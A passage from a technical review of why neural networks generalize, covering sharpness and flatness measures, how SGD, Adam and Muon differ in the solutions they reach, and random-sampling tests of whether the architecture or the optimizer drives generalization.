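Han and colleagues then added a term to the loss that rewarded sharp solutions, which delayed generalization even in image and language models that don't normally show grokking. They concluded that relative flatness is potentially necessary for generalization if the training data represent the wider distribution well.

However, the term they added used an approximation that can change when the predictions don't. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, writes it for one example as

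‖W‖²·‖h‖²·(1 − ‖p‖²),

where W is the last layer's weight matrix, h is the input to that layer and p is the list of predicted probabilities. Adding the same vector to every row of W raises all the class scores equally. The probabilities stay the same, but ‖W‖ can grow without limit.

Opazo compared 45 pairs of networks. The two networks in each pair made matching predictions, but the approximation was 100 times as large for one as for the other. After a single training step with the added term, the predictions no longer matched in any pair. In all five pairs of fully trained ResNets, the largest difference in a predicted probability was at least 0.99. When Opazo removed the average row from W before computing the term, the paired networks' predictions still matched after training.

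The hundredfold difference was deliberate, and ordinary networks had much smaller differences. In longer CIFAR-10 runs, the original term still lowered accuracy by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 11.9 points after Opazo removed the term and made scheduled changes to the optimizer. The term clearly can reduce generalization, but these experiments don't show whether flatness itself is necessary.

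### A measure based on Fisher information

Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, proposed the measure

tr(G⁻¹H),

where G is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how the predicted probabilities change as the parameters move. At a minimum, an invertible change of variables affects G and H in ways that cancel.

With the squared loss, G and H are the same matrix up to a constant at an exact fit, so they cancel and the measure depends only on the number of directions in which the loss curves. In the product model, if we leave out the flat direction, where G has no inverse, the measure equals 1 at every exact fit, so it can't distinguish between them. With cross-entropy, which Ahmed and colleagues used, G and H can differ.

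Their experiments used only the diagonal of G, which loses exact invariance. In the MNIST batch-size comparison, the result was about 500 times the ordinary trace of H at every batch size, so it ranked the networks no differently. They also varied the learning rate, using SGD with batches of 128 and one random seed:

| Learning rate | MNIST measure | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 measure | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
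|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 73,102 | 96.8% | 1,176,416 | 71.7% |
| 0.01 | 7,629 | 98.1% | 386,314 | 80.7% |
| 0.05 | 168 | 98.5% | 148,640 | 74.8% |
| 0.1 | 3,668 | 97.7% | 95,287 | 60.9% |

The flattest network was the most accurate on MNIST but the least accurate on CIFAR-10. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-10 result to unstable training at a learning rate of 0.1, which would have kept the network from reaching a proper minimum. That explanation is plausible, but it means that flatness is informative only if we already know that training has converged.

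They state that flatter minima generalize better, but their theory doesn't show this. Their bound has the sharpness measure in the denominator, so as printed it allows a larger gap between training and test loss for flatter solutions.

### When the flattest exact fit is a good one

Rescaling a solution's weights can make it arbitrarily sharp, but there is a limit to how flat it can become. If a model computes the product xy = p, its sharpness, measured by x² + y², is at least 2|p|, with equality when x and y have the same size. This minimum depends only on the function, so it can be used to compare functions regardless of how their weights are scaled.

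In matrix factorization, tr(H) is roughly proportional to the sum of squared entries in the two factors if the measurements cover the matrix evenly. The smallest possible value of that sum is twice the matrix's nuclear norm, which explains the link between tr(H) and the nuclear norm mentioned earlier. With enough such measurements, the flattest exact fit recovers the true low-rank matrix. Ding and colleagues proved results of this kind in 2024.

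*Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar, 2026) extends this approach to two-layer networks with ReLU and similar units. The authors study multi-index models, in which the label depends only on the input's components along a few directions.

For ReLU units, the calculation resembles the one for xy. Let a be a hidden unit's output weight when its input weights have length one. If we multiply the input weights by α and divide a by α, the unit contributes about

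½(α² + d·a²/α²)

to tr(H) for random Gaussian inputs with d entries. The best α reduces this to √d·|a|. The flattest version of the whole network therefore has a trace of about √d times the sum of the sizes of its output weights.

This penalizes memorization because hidden units that point away from the true directions produce outputs almost unrelated to the labels, so the network needs large output weights to fit the data. Vardhan and colleagues proved that for a class of such networks with ReLU units, even the flattest rescaled version has a trace at least about √n times their lower bound on the trace of any exact fit, where n is the number of training examples.

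They also proved that under stronger conditions, every exact fit whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum has low average error on new inputs. The inputs must be Gaussian, a two-layer network must be able to approximate the true function closely, and the label noise must shrink faster than 1/n. The theorem doesn't rank solutions far from the flattest or show that any optimizer reaches the flattest ones.

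The experiments fixed the hidden weights and solved for the flattest output weights instead of training the whole network. The flattest solutions generalized well when the labels combined five directions. They failed to generalize when the network used ReLU units and the labels depended on a single direction, and also when the labels came from a function of 50 directions that two-layer networks approximate poorly.

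The flattest exact fit can also be wrong. Vardhan and colleagues cite a 2023 counterexample by Wen, Ma and Li, in which a two-layer network with bias terms is trained on XOR with inputs whose entries are all +1 or −1. Because every training input is a corner of the set they form, the network can memorize the data with a very flat solution. In a simpler example, the diagonal network for w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, the flattest fit is (5, 0), which is wrong if the true weights are (0, 2.5).

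The right measure of sharpness also depends on the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues showed that in a simplified diagonal network, one form of adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the weights' sizes and another equals the largest weight. The first suits sparse problems, and the second suits problems where many weights matter. Among 200 networks trained on a sparse problem, the first measure had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with test loss.

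### What sharpness implies about a new input

With the squared loss, the Hessian at an exact fit depends only on how the model's outputs on the training inputs change with its parameters. Inferring anything from sharpness about the model's behavior on new inputs therefore requires further assumptions.

Low sharpness is evidence that the model has learned the right function when three conditions hold. The sharpness measure must reflect the function and not just the scale of the weights, and the true function must score low on it. We also need to know that the solution is close to the flattest possible, because the multi-index theorem guarantees nothing about moderately flat ones. Low-rank recovery with enough measurements meets all three conditions.

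For the multi-index models, the guarantee covers the average error, not the error of each prediction. If the average squared error is 0.01, the error can exceed 1 on at most 1% of inputs, but the theorem can't be used to tell which ones. The guarantee also applies only to new inputs from the same distribution as the training data. On unfamiliar kinds of input, the flatter CLIP models did worse.

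## SGD, Adam and Muon compared in trained networks

Curvature only indirectly indicates how a network will behave on new inputs. A more direct approach is to train the same network with different optimizers and test the trained networks. The conclusions from these comparisons have changed several times since 2017.

### The case against adaptive methods

Wilson and colleagues, who built the dataset on which Adam fails, also trained networks on four practical tasks: classifying CIFAR-10 images, predicting the next character of *War and Peace*, and two kinds of sentence parsing. SGD, with or without momentum, gave the best held-out results on all four. On CIFAR-10, its test error was 7.65%, compared with 9.60% for RMSProp, the best adaptive method. Some of the other gaps were small. In one parsing task, SGD's best score was 91.24, after 31 passes through the data, and Adam's was 91.11, after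 6. Wilson and colleagues concluded that practitioners should reconsider using adaptive methods.

Balles and Hennig replied in *Dissecting Adam* (2017) that the constructed dataset is evidence against taking the sign of the gradient, not against giving each parameter its own step size. Popular adaptive methods do both. Their paper describes an adaptive method whose first step matches gradient descent's, and the construction doesn't apply to it.

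The practical results depended on tuning. Wilson and colleagues had tuned only the learning rate and its decay, leaving Adam's other settings at their defaults. Choi, Shallue and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with the same code in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019) and found the same gap. When they also tuned momentum and ε, all four optimizers reached nearly the same test error.

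Adam behaves like momentum when ε is very large, so Adam with ideal settings can't do worse than momentum. In their experiments, well-tuned adaptive methods never did worse than SGD or momentum, and on a Transformer language model, Adam needed 60% as many steps as momentum to reach the target loss.

This undermines the claim that Adam generalizes worse in practice, but it doesn't show that the optimizers find similar solutions. Choi and colleagues got their best ImageNet result from NAdam, a variant of Adam, with ε = 9,475. With ε that large, the adaptive part of the update has almost no effect. Adam with a small ε may still tend to find different solutions than SGD.

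### A straight boundary and a bent one

Vasudeva and colleagues found a task on which sign descent and gradient descent provably learn different features. Each input has two informative numbers, x₁ and x₂. In one of their simulations, the positive examples form two clusters centered at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3), and the negative examples form one cluster centered at (−0.375, 0). The best possible boundary is bent and puts a point on the positive side roughly when 2x₁ + |x₂| is positive. A straight boundary at x₁ = 0 also classifies most points correctly but doesn't use x₂.

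In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and fixed output weights, gradient descent turned every unit toward (1, 0) or (−1, 0), which produced a straight boundary. Sign descent turned the units with positive output weights toward (1, 1) or (1, −1) and the others toward (−1, 0), which produced a bent boundary.

The difference arises because the two positive clusters' effects on one weight nearly cancel. Suppose a unit has a positive output weight and input weights that point 10° above the x₁ axis. Both clusters activate it and pull its second input weight in opposite directions, but the upper cluster activates it slightly more often, so a small upward pull remains. At a noise level of 0.1, the paper's gradient formula makes this pull about 3% as large as the pull on the first weight. Under gradient descent, the second weight therefore grows only about 3% as fast as the first, and the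 unit turns toward the x₁ axis. Sign descent changes both weights by the same amount, so the unit turns toward 45°.

For units with negative output weights, sign descent pushes the second weight toward zero, overshoots and reverses at the next step, so only the first weight keeps growing. When half the units have positive output weights, the sum over all units gives a boundary at 3x₁ + |x₂| = 0. Sign descent therefore labels the point (−0.1, 0.4) positive, as the best classifier does, while gradient descent labels it negative.

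The theorems assume unlimited data, no momentum and a loss that is linear in the score. Vasudeva and colleagues proved a related result for Adam with β₁ and β₂ close to 1, but only for clusters without noise. Simulations with 5,000 examples and the logistic loss gave the same two shapes, but Adam's test accuracy was only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points higher. The clusters also overlap, so the theorems describe which features a network learns rather than which exact fit it reaches.

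### Spurious features

The difference can be much larger when the training data contain a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in training but not in general. Neural networks often learn simple or dominant features first, or learn only those, a tendency called simplicity bias. If those features are spurious, the network may fail when they stop predicting the label.

Vasudeva and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits. One class contained zeros with a small red patch in the corner, and the other contained ones and twos with a green patch. At test time, they swapped the colors. They also built "dominoes", images with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. The vehicle always determined the label, and the digit matched the label 95% of the time. The table gives accuracy in percent. For the dominoes, this is the accuracy on the combination of digit and vehicle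 where the network did worst.

| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with patch colors swapped | 66.6 | 86 |
| Dominoes | 0.8 | 14.2 |
| Dominoes with the digit blacked out | 1.7 | 20.6 |
| Dominoes after retraining the last layer on balanced data | 71.0 | 84.7 |

In the patch experiment, the SGD network agreed with a linear classifier on 95.5% of test images and the Adam network on 84%, which fits the idea that SGD learned a simpler function.

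The two optimizers' domino results differed only in degree. Adam's network still misclassified about 86% of the images in its worst group. Retraining only the last layer raised accuracy sharply for both optimizers, so both networks had learned a good deal about vehicles but relied mostly on the digits.

Adam also had better worst-group accuracy and slightly better average accuracy on four standard benchmarks: Waterbirds (birds photographed against land or water), CelebA (hair color in celebrity photographs), MultiNLI (the logical relation between two sentences) and CivilComments (toxic online comments). Vasudeva and colleagues don't recommend Adam in every case, because simplicity bias can improve accuracy on ordinary test data.

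### All components at once

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) studies what happens when an optimizer lacks this bias. In a two-layer linear network, gradient descent from small initial weights learns the strongest components first, as shown earlier, while spectral descent increases them all at the same rate.

Each component is a product of two singular values, one from each layer. Under spectral descent, both grow at a rate of 1, so the product grows like t² and reaches a strength of s at time √s. A component of strength 1 finishes at time 1, and one of strength 4 finishes at time 2. Weak components therefore finish first, the reverse of the order under gradient descent.

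This produces different models even at the same loss. Suppose the network is trained on every entry of a matrix with components of strength 4 and 1, and training stops when the squared-error loss falls to ½. By then, gradient descent has learned strengths of about 4 and 0, while spectral descent has learned 3 and 1.

Dragutinović and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits. They added one bright pixel to each image, in a position that depended on the digit, so either the shape or the pixel was enough to identify the digit. The network trained with SGD relied on the shape alone for longer than the one trained with Muon. On images where the two features disagreed, the final SGD network followed the shape more often and the final Muon network followed the pixel more often.

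When the pixel was faint, SGD reached higher accuracy than Muon on digits without the pixel, because the shape was the stronger feature and SGD learned it first. When the pixel was the dominant feature because it was bright, Muon did better because it learned both the pixel and the shape.

This helps reconcile the result with Adam's success on the colored patches. SGD didn't always learn a single pixel before the shape of a digit, even though the pixel is always the simpler cue in the everyday sense. The order depended on how strong each feature was in the data. SGD's bias is therefore harmful when the spurious feature is the stronger one and helpful when it is weaker.

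One limitation is that Dragutinović and colleagues compared each optimizer's peak accuracy on the digit-only images. Someone who didn't already know which feature was spurious wouldn't have this test set to help them decide when to stop training.

### Combinations missing from the training data

The routing task of Dragutinović and colleagues is a clearer example of how two networks can fit the training data exactly but behave differently. The network has seven sources and seven destinations. Each source represents the numbers 1 to 4 with its own set of four vectors, and the network must map each number to the same target vector regardless of source and destination. Each source and destination has its own linear layer, and all of them share a 64 × 64 hidden layer.

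Training covered only two destinations per source, or 14 of the 49 possible pairs. SGD and spectral descent both fit these pairs perfectly. On the other 35 pairs, the SGD network also gave the right outputs, but the spectral-descent network didn't. The hidden layer had a rank of about 4 after SGD, matching the dimension of the task, and a much higher effective rank after spectral descent.

The task is a form of matrix completion. The network's full map from sources to destinations is a 7 × 7 grid of blocks, and the training data cover 14 of them. A rank-four matrix can fit the whole grid by using the same rule everywhere. The structure shared by all the pairs gives the strongest signal, so gradient descent can learn it before the details of any one pair and then has little error left to reduce. Spectral descent strengthens the weaker directions just as quickly as the stronger ones, which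 lets the network fit each pair separately.

Dragutinović and colleagues proved a similar difference for a simplified attention layer, the part of a Transformer that combines information from different positions. Starting from small weights, gradient descent learns the layer's units, called heads, one at a time, while spectral descent learns them together. The proof assumes that the heads' initial weights line up with the main directions in the data.

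They also trained a two-layer Transformer to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The model trained with SGD handled the unseen step of −2 nearly as well as the familiar step of 2, but the one trained with Muon did poorly on it. Changing the order of the training data didn't help Muon, but forcing the weights to learn in sequence did. This is good evidence that learning everything at once caused the failure, at least in this small model.

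### Evidence that Muon's features transfer better

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a much more favorable view of Muon in a June paper, *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*. They trained a ResNet-18 and a small Vision Transformer on ImageNet, and two GPT-2 language models with 124 million and 354 million parameters on web text. They then tested the image models on blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged images, and the language models on text with typing errors. Muon had the best average result for all four models, although SGD was slightly better on two of the four kinds of image damage with the ResNet.

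They also adapted the models to new tasks. For images, they kept the network fixed and trained a new linear classifier on its features. Muon matched or beat SGD and Adam for every combination of network and task, while SGD beat Adam on the ResNet but lost to it on the Vision Transformer. For text, they fine-tuned the whole model on three sets of instructions, and the models pretrained with Muon had lower loss than those pretrained with Adam.

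Ruan and colleagues linked these results to the variety of a network's features, which they measured by the effective rank of its hidden activations. The effective rank, averaged over the Vision Transformer's layers, was 6.9 for Muon, 3.4 for SGD and 1.9 for Adam. They also found larger margins, but they defined the margin as the raw gap between the right class's score and the next highest, without dividing by the size of the weights, so a network can widen it by scaling up its scores.

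The two papers tested different things:

| | Dragutinović and colleagues | Ruan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | Muon or spectral descent with SGD | Muon with Adam, and with SGD on images |
| Data | Small artificial tasks | ImageNet and web text |
| What changed at test time | Missing combinations or a removed cue | Damaged inputs or new tasks |
| Training on the new task | None | A new classifier or full fine-tuning |
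| Basis of comparison | Perfect fit (routing) or peak accuracy (digits) | Equal training budgets |

The papers agree that Muon spreads learning over more directions. In the routing task, the extra directions hold separate solutions for separate pairs, and the network cannot correct them on an unseen pair. In transfer learning, a new classifier can use the directions that help and ignore the rest. High effective rank can therefore indicate memorization in the routing task and useful variety in transfer learning.

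Neither study establishes how large language models would behave if trained with a different optimizer. The tasks on which SGD did best were built to contain one shared rule, and Ruan and colleagues didn't test whether their models could apply a rule to combinations withheld from training. They also left SGD out of the GPT-2 comparison because it doesn't train such models effectively.

### Language models after fine-tuning

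In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (November 2026), Li, Gai and colleagues found that Muon's advantage in language models can disappear with more pretraining data. They pretrained nearly 600 models with 30 million to 600 million parameters, then did about 29,000 fine-tuning runs. They measured how well each model learned the new task and how much it forgot about ordinary text.

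With each optimizer tuned for the lowest pretraining loss, Muon always reached a lower loss than AdamW. Muon's models were also better after fine-tuning when there was little pretraining data, but with enough data, AdamW's models learned the new task better and forgot less. For a set of mathematics questions, AdamW's models became the better ones at 320 pretraining tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter in the 30-million-parameter model, but at only 10 in the 600-million-parameter model.

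To explain this, Li and colleagues treated fine-tuning as a disturbance to the model's scores and asked how much disturbance a correct answer can withstand. They divided the gap between the right answer's score and the average wrong score by the standard deviation of the wrong scores. With a gap of 10, this ratio is 5 if the standard deviation is 2, but 2.5 if it is 4. In the second case, some wrong answers probably score much closer to the right one. Models trained with Muon had the higher ratio at small data budgets, while those trained with AdamW had the higher ratio at large ones.

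They proved part of this pattern for a single matrix that stores random facts. After one step from zero, gradient descent has a higher ratio than exact spectral descent if there are enough facts per dimension, and its advantage approaches a factor of 3π/8, or about 18%. The theorem covers only one step of gradient descent, not AdamW, so it supports the explanation but doesn't establish it for language models.

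These findings appear to conflict with the results of Ruan and colleagues, whose GPT-2 models were trained on at least twice the usual guideline of about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, Li and colleagues would expect AdamW to do better for many models of similar size. However, Ruan and colleagues measured only performance on the new task and did not measure forgetting, and they used different fine-tuning data.

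The fine-tuning optimizer also matters. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, pretrained GPT-2 models with AdamW and with Muon. The average stable rank of the weight matrices, another measure of how evenly singular values are spread, was 66 for AdamW and 115 for Muon. In their tests, fine-tuning with the optimizer used in pretraining gave the best balance between learning and forgetting. Qu and colleagues also found that switching an Adam-pretrained model to Muon hurt performance, though less with LoRA, which restricts fine-tuning to low-rank changes in the weights.

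Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned all their language models with Adam, which by this account should have put the Muon models at a disadvantage, so their result for Muon is more convincing. But the rule may not be general. Li and colleagues found that AdamW was better for fine-tuning models pretrained with AdamW, while neither optimizer was consistently better for those pretrained with Muon.

Liu and colleagues reported that Muon lost its advantage on reasoning tasks such as mathematics after fine-tuning. An experiment with an artificial language suggested that Muon tends to memorize by rote, which could make patterns harder to learn from a small dataset. This agrees with the routing result, but the experiment doesn't prove that memorization caused the weaker results in mathematics.

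### Confounds in optimizer comparisons

Tuning affects the newer studies too. Ruan and colleagues tuned the learning rate and its schedule separately for each optimizer, much as Wilson and colleagues had, but not ε. Their finding that SGD beats Adam on a convolutional network might change if they tuned ε as well.

Another problem is that a faster optimizer may have reached a lower loss when training stops. Ruan and colleagues proved, for a simple classifier, that Muon has a larger margin than Adam at the same loss, but in their experiments they compared the optimizers after the same amount of training instead. Some of Muon's advantage could come from having reached a lower loss. This can't explain the routing result, because both networks had fitted the training pairs perfectly.

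Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* by comparing runs at matched training loss. They varied p, the power to which Adam raises its average of squared gradients before dividing by it. With p = 0 the method resembles momentum, and with p = ½ it is Adam. In controlled experiments, matching the loss removed most of the differences between learning rates, but changing p still changed how the updates were distributed among parameters. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a larger p lowered the loss on most images but could raise it on the hardest ones, a difference that average accuracy can hide.

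Weight decay can affect the weights differently depending on the optimizer. If we add the penalty ½λw² to the loss, SGD shrinks every weight at the same relative rate. Adam divides the whole gradient, including the penalty's part, by √v̂, the root of a running average of squared gradients, so it shrinks weights with large gradients less. AdamW avoids this by shrinking the weights in a separate step. Two runs with the same λ can therefore have different explicit penalties, and a difference between their solutions may come from those penalties rather than from implicit bias.

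Batch size can also change how optimizers compare. As shown earlier, Adam can lose its ℓ∞ bias on separable data when it processes one example at a time. Choi and colleagues used one batch size per task and listed this as a limitation, because earlier studies had found that differences in training speed between optimizers grow with batch size.

### Choosing an optimizer for its solutions

Pascanu and colleagues argue that researchers should design optimizers to reach solutions with particular properties, even if training takes longer. In one example, they trained small networks in sequence on three versions of a digit dataset, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Networks trained with Shampoo, an optimizer that uses past gradients to rescale the update to each weight matrix as a whole, had higher average accuracy across the three tasks than those trained with SGD or AdamW, because they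 forgot less of the earlier tasks. Their hidden representations also had a lower effective rank.

Their other example is an optimizer that encourages sparsity by multiplying each parameter's gradient by |w|^β, with β above zero. Small weights barely move, so training relies on the ones that are already large. Many weights stay near zero and can be removed. With β = 1 and very small steps, this optimizer matches the earlier model in which w = u², apart from a constant factor in speed.

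Pascanu and colleagues acknowledge that this equivalence may make a new optimizer unnecessary, since changing the model's parameters can have the same effect. But they argue that some biases are easier to build into the optimizer. Also, people who fine-tune a pretrained model usually can't change its architecture, but they can change how they train it.

Another objection is that a system should learn from data instead of relying on preferences chosen by hand. Pascanu and colleagues reply that every training method already has biases, so it is better to understand them and choose them deliberately.

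Predicting which bias an update rule will produce is harder. If Shampoo uses only the current gradient UΣVᵀ, its update reduces to UVᵀ, the same as spectral descent. Yet Shampoo lowered the effective rank of the representations in the forgetting experiment, while Muon raised it in the models of Ruan and colleagues. The networks, tasks and use of past gradients all differed, so these results don't contradict each other, but they make it risky to infer a property of the solution from the form of the update.

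Designers would also need to know which bias suits the data. In the digit-and-pixel task, the right choice between SGD and Muon depended on the brightness of one pixel. Even when designers know which bias they want, the optimizer that has it may be impractical. Dragutinović and colleagues acknowledge that SGD, which found the shared rule in their small Transformer, is still too unstable for training large models.

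## How much the optimizer decides and how much the architecture does

The update rule can change which solution a network reaches, but the architecture may matter much more. Most of the parameter settings that fit the data may compute similar functions, in which case almost any optimizer would reach one of them. Chiang, Ni and colleagues proposed this explanation in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023). They called it the volume hypothesis, the idea that good solutions fill far more of the parameter space than bad ones.

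Researchers test the hypothesis by drawing all of a network's parameters at random, discarding the network if it misclassifies any training example, and repeating. This procedure uses no gradients, so if the networks they keep do well on new data, the optimizer can't be the reason.

### Random fits of one equation

Suppose we draw both weights in the earlier equation, w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, from a standard normal distribution and keep only the pairs that solve it within a tiny tolerance. Their predictions on the input (2, −1) average 0, with a standard deviation of about 2.24.

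Gradient descent gives exactly the same distribution of predictions if its starting points come from the same normal distribution. It corrects the error along (1, 2) and leaves the rest of the random start unchanged. Sign descent from the same starts gives predictions that average 1.67, with a standard deviation of 2.36. The choice of optimizer shifts the average prediction, but by less than the spread caused by the random start.

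This linear model computes a different function for every setting of its weights. In a deep network, many settings compute the same function, and some functions correspond to a much larger volume of settings than others.

### How often SGD finds each function

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2021) compared how often SGD finds a function with how often networks with random weights compute it, counting only those that fit the training data. The networks had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and classified handwritten digits as even or odd. Each SGD run used the same 10,000 training images and stopped once the network classified them all correctly. A "function" means the labels a network gives 100 test images, so there are about 10³⁰ possible functions.

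They repeated the training a million times. Directly sampling random networks that fit the data would have taken far too long, so they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, which describes random networks exactly in the limit of infinite width.

The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random fits. For the most common functions, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the random fits.

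Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for Adam, AdaGrad and RMSProp, and for other networks trained on clothing images and film reviews. They concluded that the architecture is the main reason networks generalize at all, and that the optimizer has a secondary effect. The optimizer can still matter in practice. When they trained with Adam, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the test error from 1.13% to 2.67%.

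This experiment is not very sensitive to differences between solutions. The networks labeled about 98 of the 100 test images correctly, so the common functions differed only on a few hard images. Errors on different images were also nearly independent. The close match may therefore mean little more than that networks found by SGD and by random sampling tend to mislabel the same images. The test images came from the same dataset as the training images, where exact fits are least likely to differ. In the routing task described earlier, the solutions found by SGD and spectral descent differed only on combinations missing from the training data.

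The match also weakened when the data were harder to fit. After Mingard and colleagues randomized 20% of the training labels, the average test error was 13.4% for SGD and 5.8% for random fits. The functions that appeared in both samples made up 99.3% of the random fits but only 24.3% of the SGD runs. Their explanation is that no small group of functions dominates the volume in this case, so other influences can matter more.

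### Guessing until a network fits

Chiang and colleagues sampled actual random networks instead of using an infinite-width approximation. They drew each of the more than 10,000 parameters of LeNet, a small convolutional network, uniformly between −1 and 1. The task was to distinguish two classes of images using only 2 to 32 training examples. LeNet can classify every training image correctly and every test image incorrectly, but the random networks that fit the training data exactly were about as accurate on test images as networks trained with SGD.

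However, they compared only networks whose losses were similar after rescaling the weights. In slides titled *Loss landscape is all you need*, they acknowledge that SGD would do much better without this restriction, because most random fits have higher losses. Once the weights are rescaled, a lower loss generally means larger margins, so the comparison holds fixed one of the main things gradient descent is thought to improve.

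Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found another problem with the work of Chiang and colleagues, who had started SGD from the same large random weights that they used for guessing. Large weights produce large scores, so the loss is close to zero as soon as the network fits the data. The gradients then become tiny, so SGD nearly stops before it can widen the margin.

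Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 LeNets on 16 images of zeros and sevens. Starting from large weights, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy, compared with 82.8% for randomly sampled networks that also fit the training images. With a standard initialization, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%. The randomly sampled networks didn't improve, because rescaling a layer doesn't change the labels this network predicts.

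Random guessing would give about 50% accuracy, so on this task the architecture accounts for a gain of about 33 percentage points, and SGD adds about 13 more. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from random fits, accuracy improved in almost every case. The functions that generalize best must therefore take up only a small part of the volume.

### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein also varied the width and depth of three kinds of network. Wider networks generalized better when trained with SGD, but random fits stayed about the same, so they concluded that the benefit of width comes from SGD. In deeper networks, random fits generalized worse, and networks trained with SGD did either worse or about the same, so they attributed the harm to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since their training sets had at most a few dozen images and deep networks often do well with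 more data.

Chiang and colleagues reported that width also helps random fits. Peleg and Hein showed that this depends on how one rescales the loss. The conclusion reversed when they used a measure more closely tied to an example's distance from the decision boundary.

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) studied the same question for matrix factorization. They proved that random fits generalize worse as the factors get wider, in a setting where gradient descent still generalizes. They also proved that random fits improve with depth.

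| Change | Random fits of image classifiers | SGD on image classifiers | Random fits in matrix factorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| More width | About the same | Better | Worse |
| More depth | Worse | Worse or about the same | Better |

The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, ?) shows why width and depth have opposite effects in factorization. In a product of two very wide random matrices, each entry is a sum of many independent terms, and the entries become nearly independent of one another. The known entries then provide almost no information about the missing one, so random fits give it values scattered around zero, while gradient descent from a small initialization makes it 4. Multiplying many random matrices, by contrast, tends to make one singular value much larger than the rest, so the product is close to rank one and most random fits put the missing entry near 4.

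Depth helps in this case because the true matrix has low rank. An architecture's bias, like an optimizer's, helps only if it suits the data.

### Why random fits can generalize

A short calculation explains how random fits can do well even if good networks are extremely rare. Let p be the probability that a random network computes the true function. A network that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs fits n random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. Among random fits, the expected share of such bad networks is therefore at most

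(1 − ε)ⁿ/p.

A random network that fits all the training data is likely to generalize well if the chance of drawing the true function is much higher than the chance that a bad network fits all the data by luck. For example, suppose only one random network in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ computes the true function. With 50,000 training examples, fewer than one in 10⁸⁵ of the random networks that fit them all is wrong on more than 5% of inputs.

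Buzaglo and colleagues proved in 2024 that p is larger than one might expect if a narrow network, called the teacher, computes the true function. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) describes the argument. A wide network can contain a copy of the teacher if its extra units always output zero, which strongly negative biases can ensure. The weights leading out of the extra units can then take any value because they multiply zero, so only the weights leading out of the teacher's units matter. If the teacher is 10 units wide and the network is 1,000 units wide, those weights make up about 1% of the weights between two hidden layers.

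The number of examples needed grows like w·W·D, where w is the teacher's width and W and D are the network's width and depth. A bound based on the total number of parameters would grow at least like W²·D.

For deep networks, this earlier work required weights from a finite set of values and mostly assumed correct labels. In October 2026, Madhow and Wang extended it to continuous weights and corrupted labels. With continuous weights, an exact copy of the teacher has zero probability, so they count approximate copies instead. This adds a factor that can grow with the teacher's depth, because small errors can build up from layer to layer.

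The guarantee for corrupted labels is weak. If a constant fraction of the labels is wrong, the error bound is roughly that fraction times the network's width, W. For a network 1,000 units wide, the bound guarantees nothing once about one label in a thousand is wrong.

The theorems also cover only new inputs from the same distribution as the training data. Two classifiers that are each wrong on at most 1% of such inputs can disagree on at most 2% of them, but they may disagree completely on other kinds of input. The theorems don't show that real optimizers pick solutions the way random sampling would, either. Madhow and Wang acknowledge that their learning rule is unrealistic and use it to isolate what the architecture contributes.

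### Training without batch noise

Other experiments keep the gradients but remove the batch noise. According to Peleg and Hein, Geiping and colleagues showed that full-batch gradient descent with explicit regularization can perform about as well as SGD, so the noise isn't essential for good test accuracy. But the regularization may partly substitute for the noise, so this doesn't show that the noise has no effect in SGD.

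Noise seems to matter even less when a network sees each example only once. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2024) compared batch sizes in single-pass training and in training that repeats the data, using two image networks and a small GPT-2 language model. For one of the image networks, they approximated a single pass with ten passes over randomly altered images. When the data repeated, small batches eventually led to better models. In single-pass training, large batches gave better models after any given number of steps, and the only advantage of small batches was that each step took less computation.

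They then tested whether noise sends training toward a different solution or only makes progress along the same path less precise. Partway through a noisy run of the language model, they raised the batch size from 64 to 512. The loss dropped quickly and then followed the curve of a run that had used large batches from the start, shifted in time. At equal loss, the model's predictions also became as similar to a large-batch model's as the predictions of two large-batch models with different random seeds are to each other.

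Vyas and colleagues proved a matching result for quadratic losses, where the average path of SGD is exactly the path of gradient descent. The proof can't rule out the slow drift toward flatter solutions described earlier, because a quadratic has the same curvature everywhere. The evidence for networks is therefore experimental.

### Pretraining of large language models

Vyas and colleagues point out that large language models mostly go through their pretraining data only once. They also rarely fit it exactly, because the same opening words can have many reasonable continuations. Even a perfect model of language would therefore have a loss well above zero.

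Theorems about the largest margin or about drift among zero-loss solutions don't apply directly to pretraining. Results about the order in which a model learns, and about how the learning rate limits sharpness, are more relevant because they don't require an exact fit.

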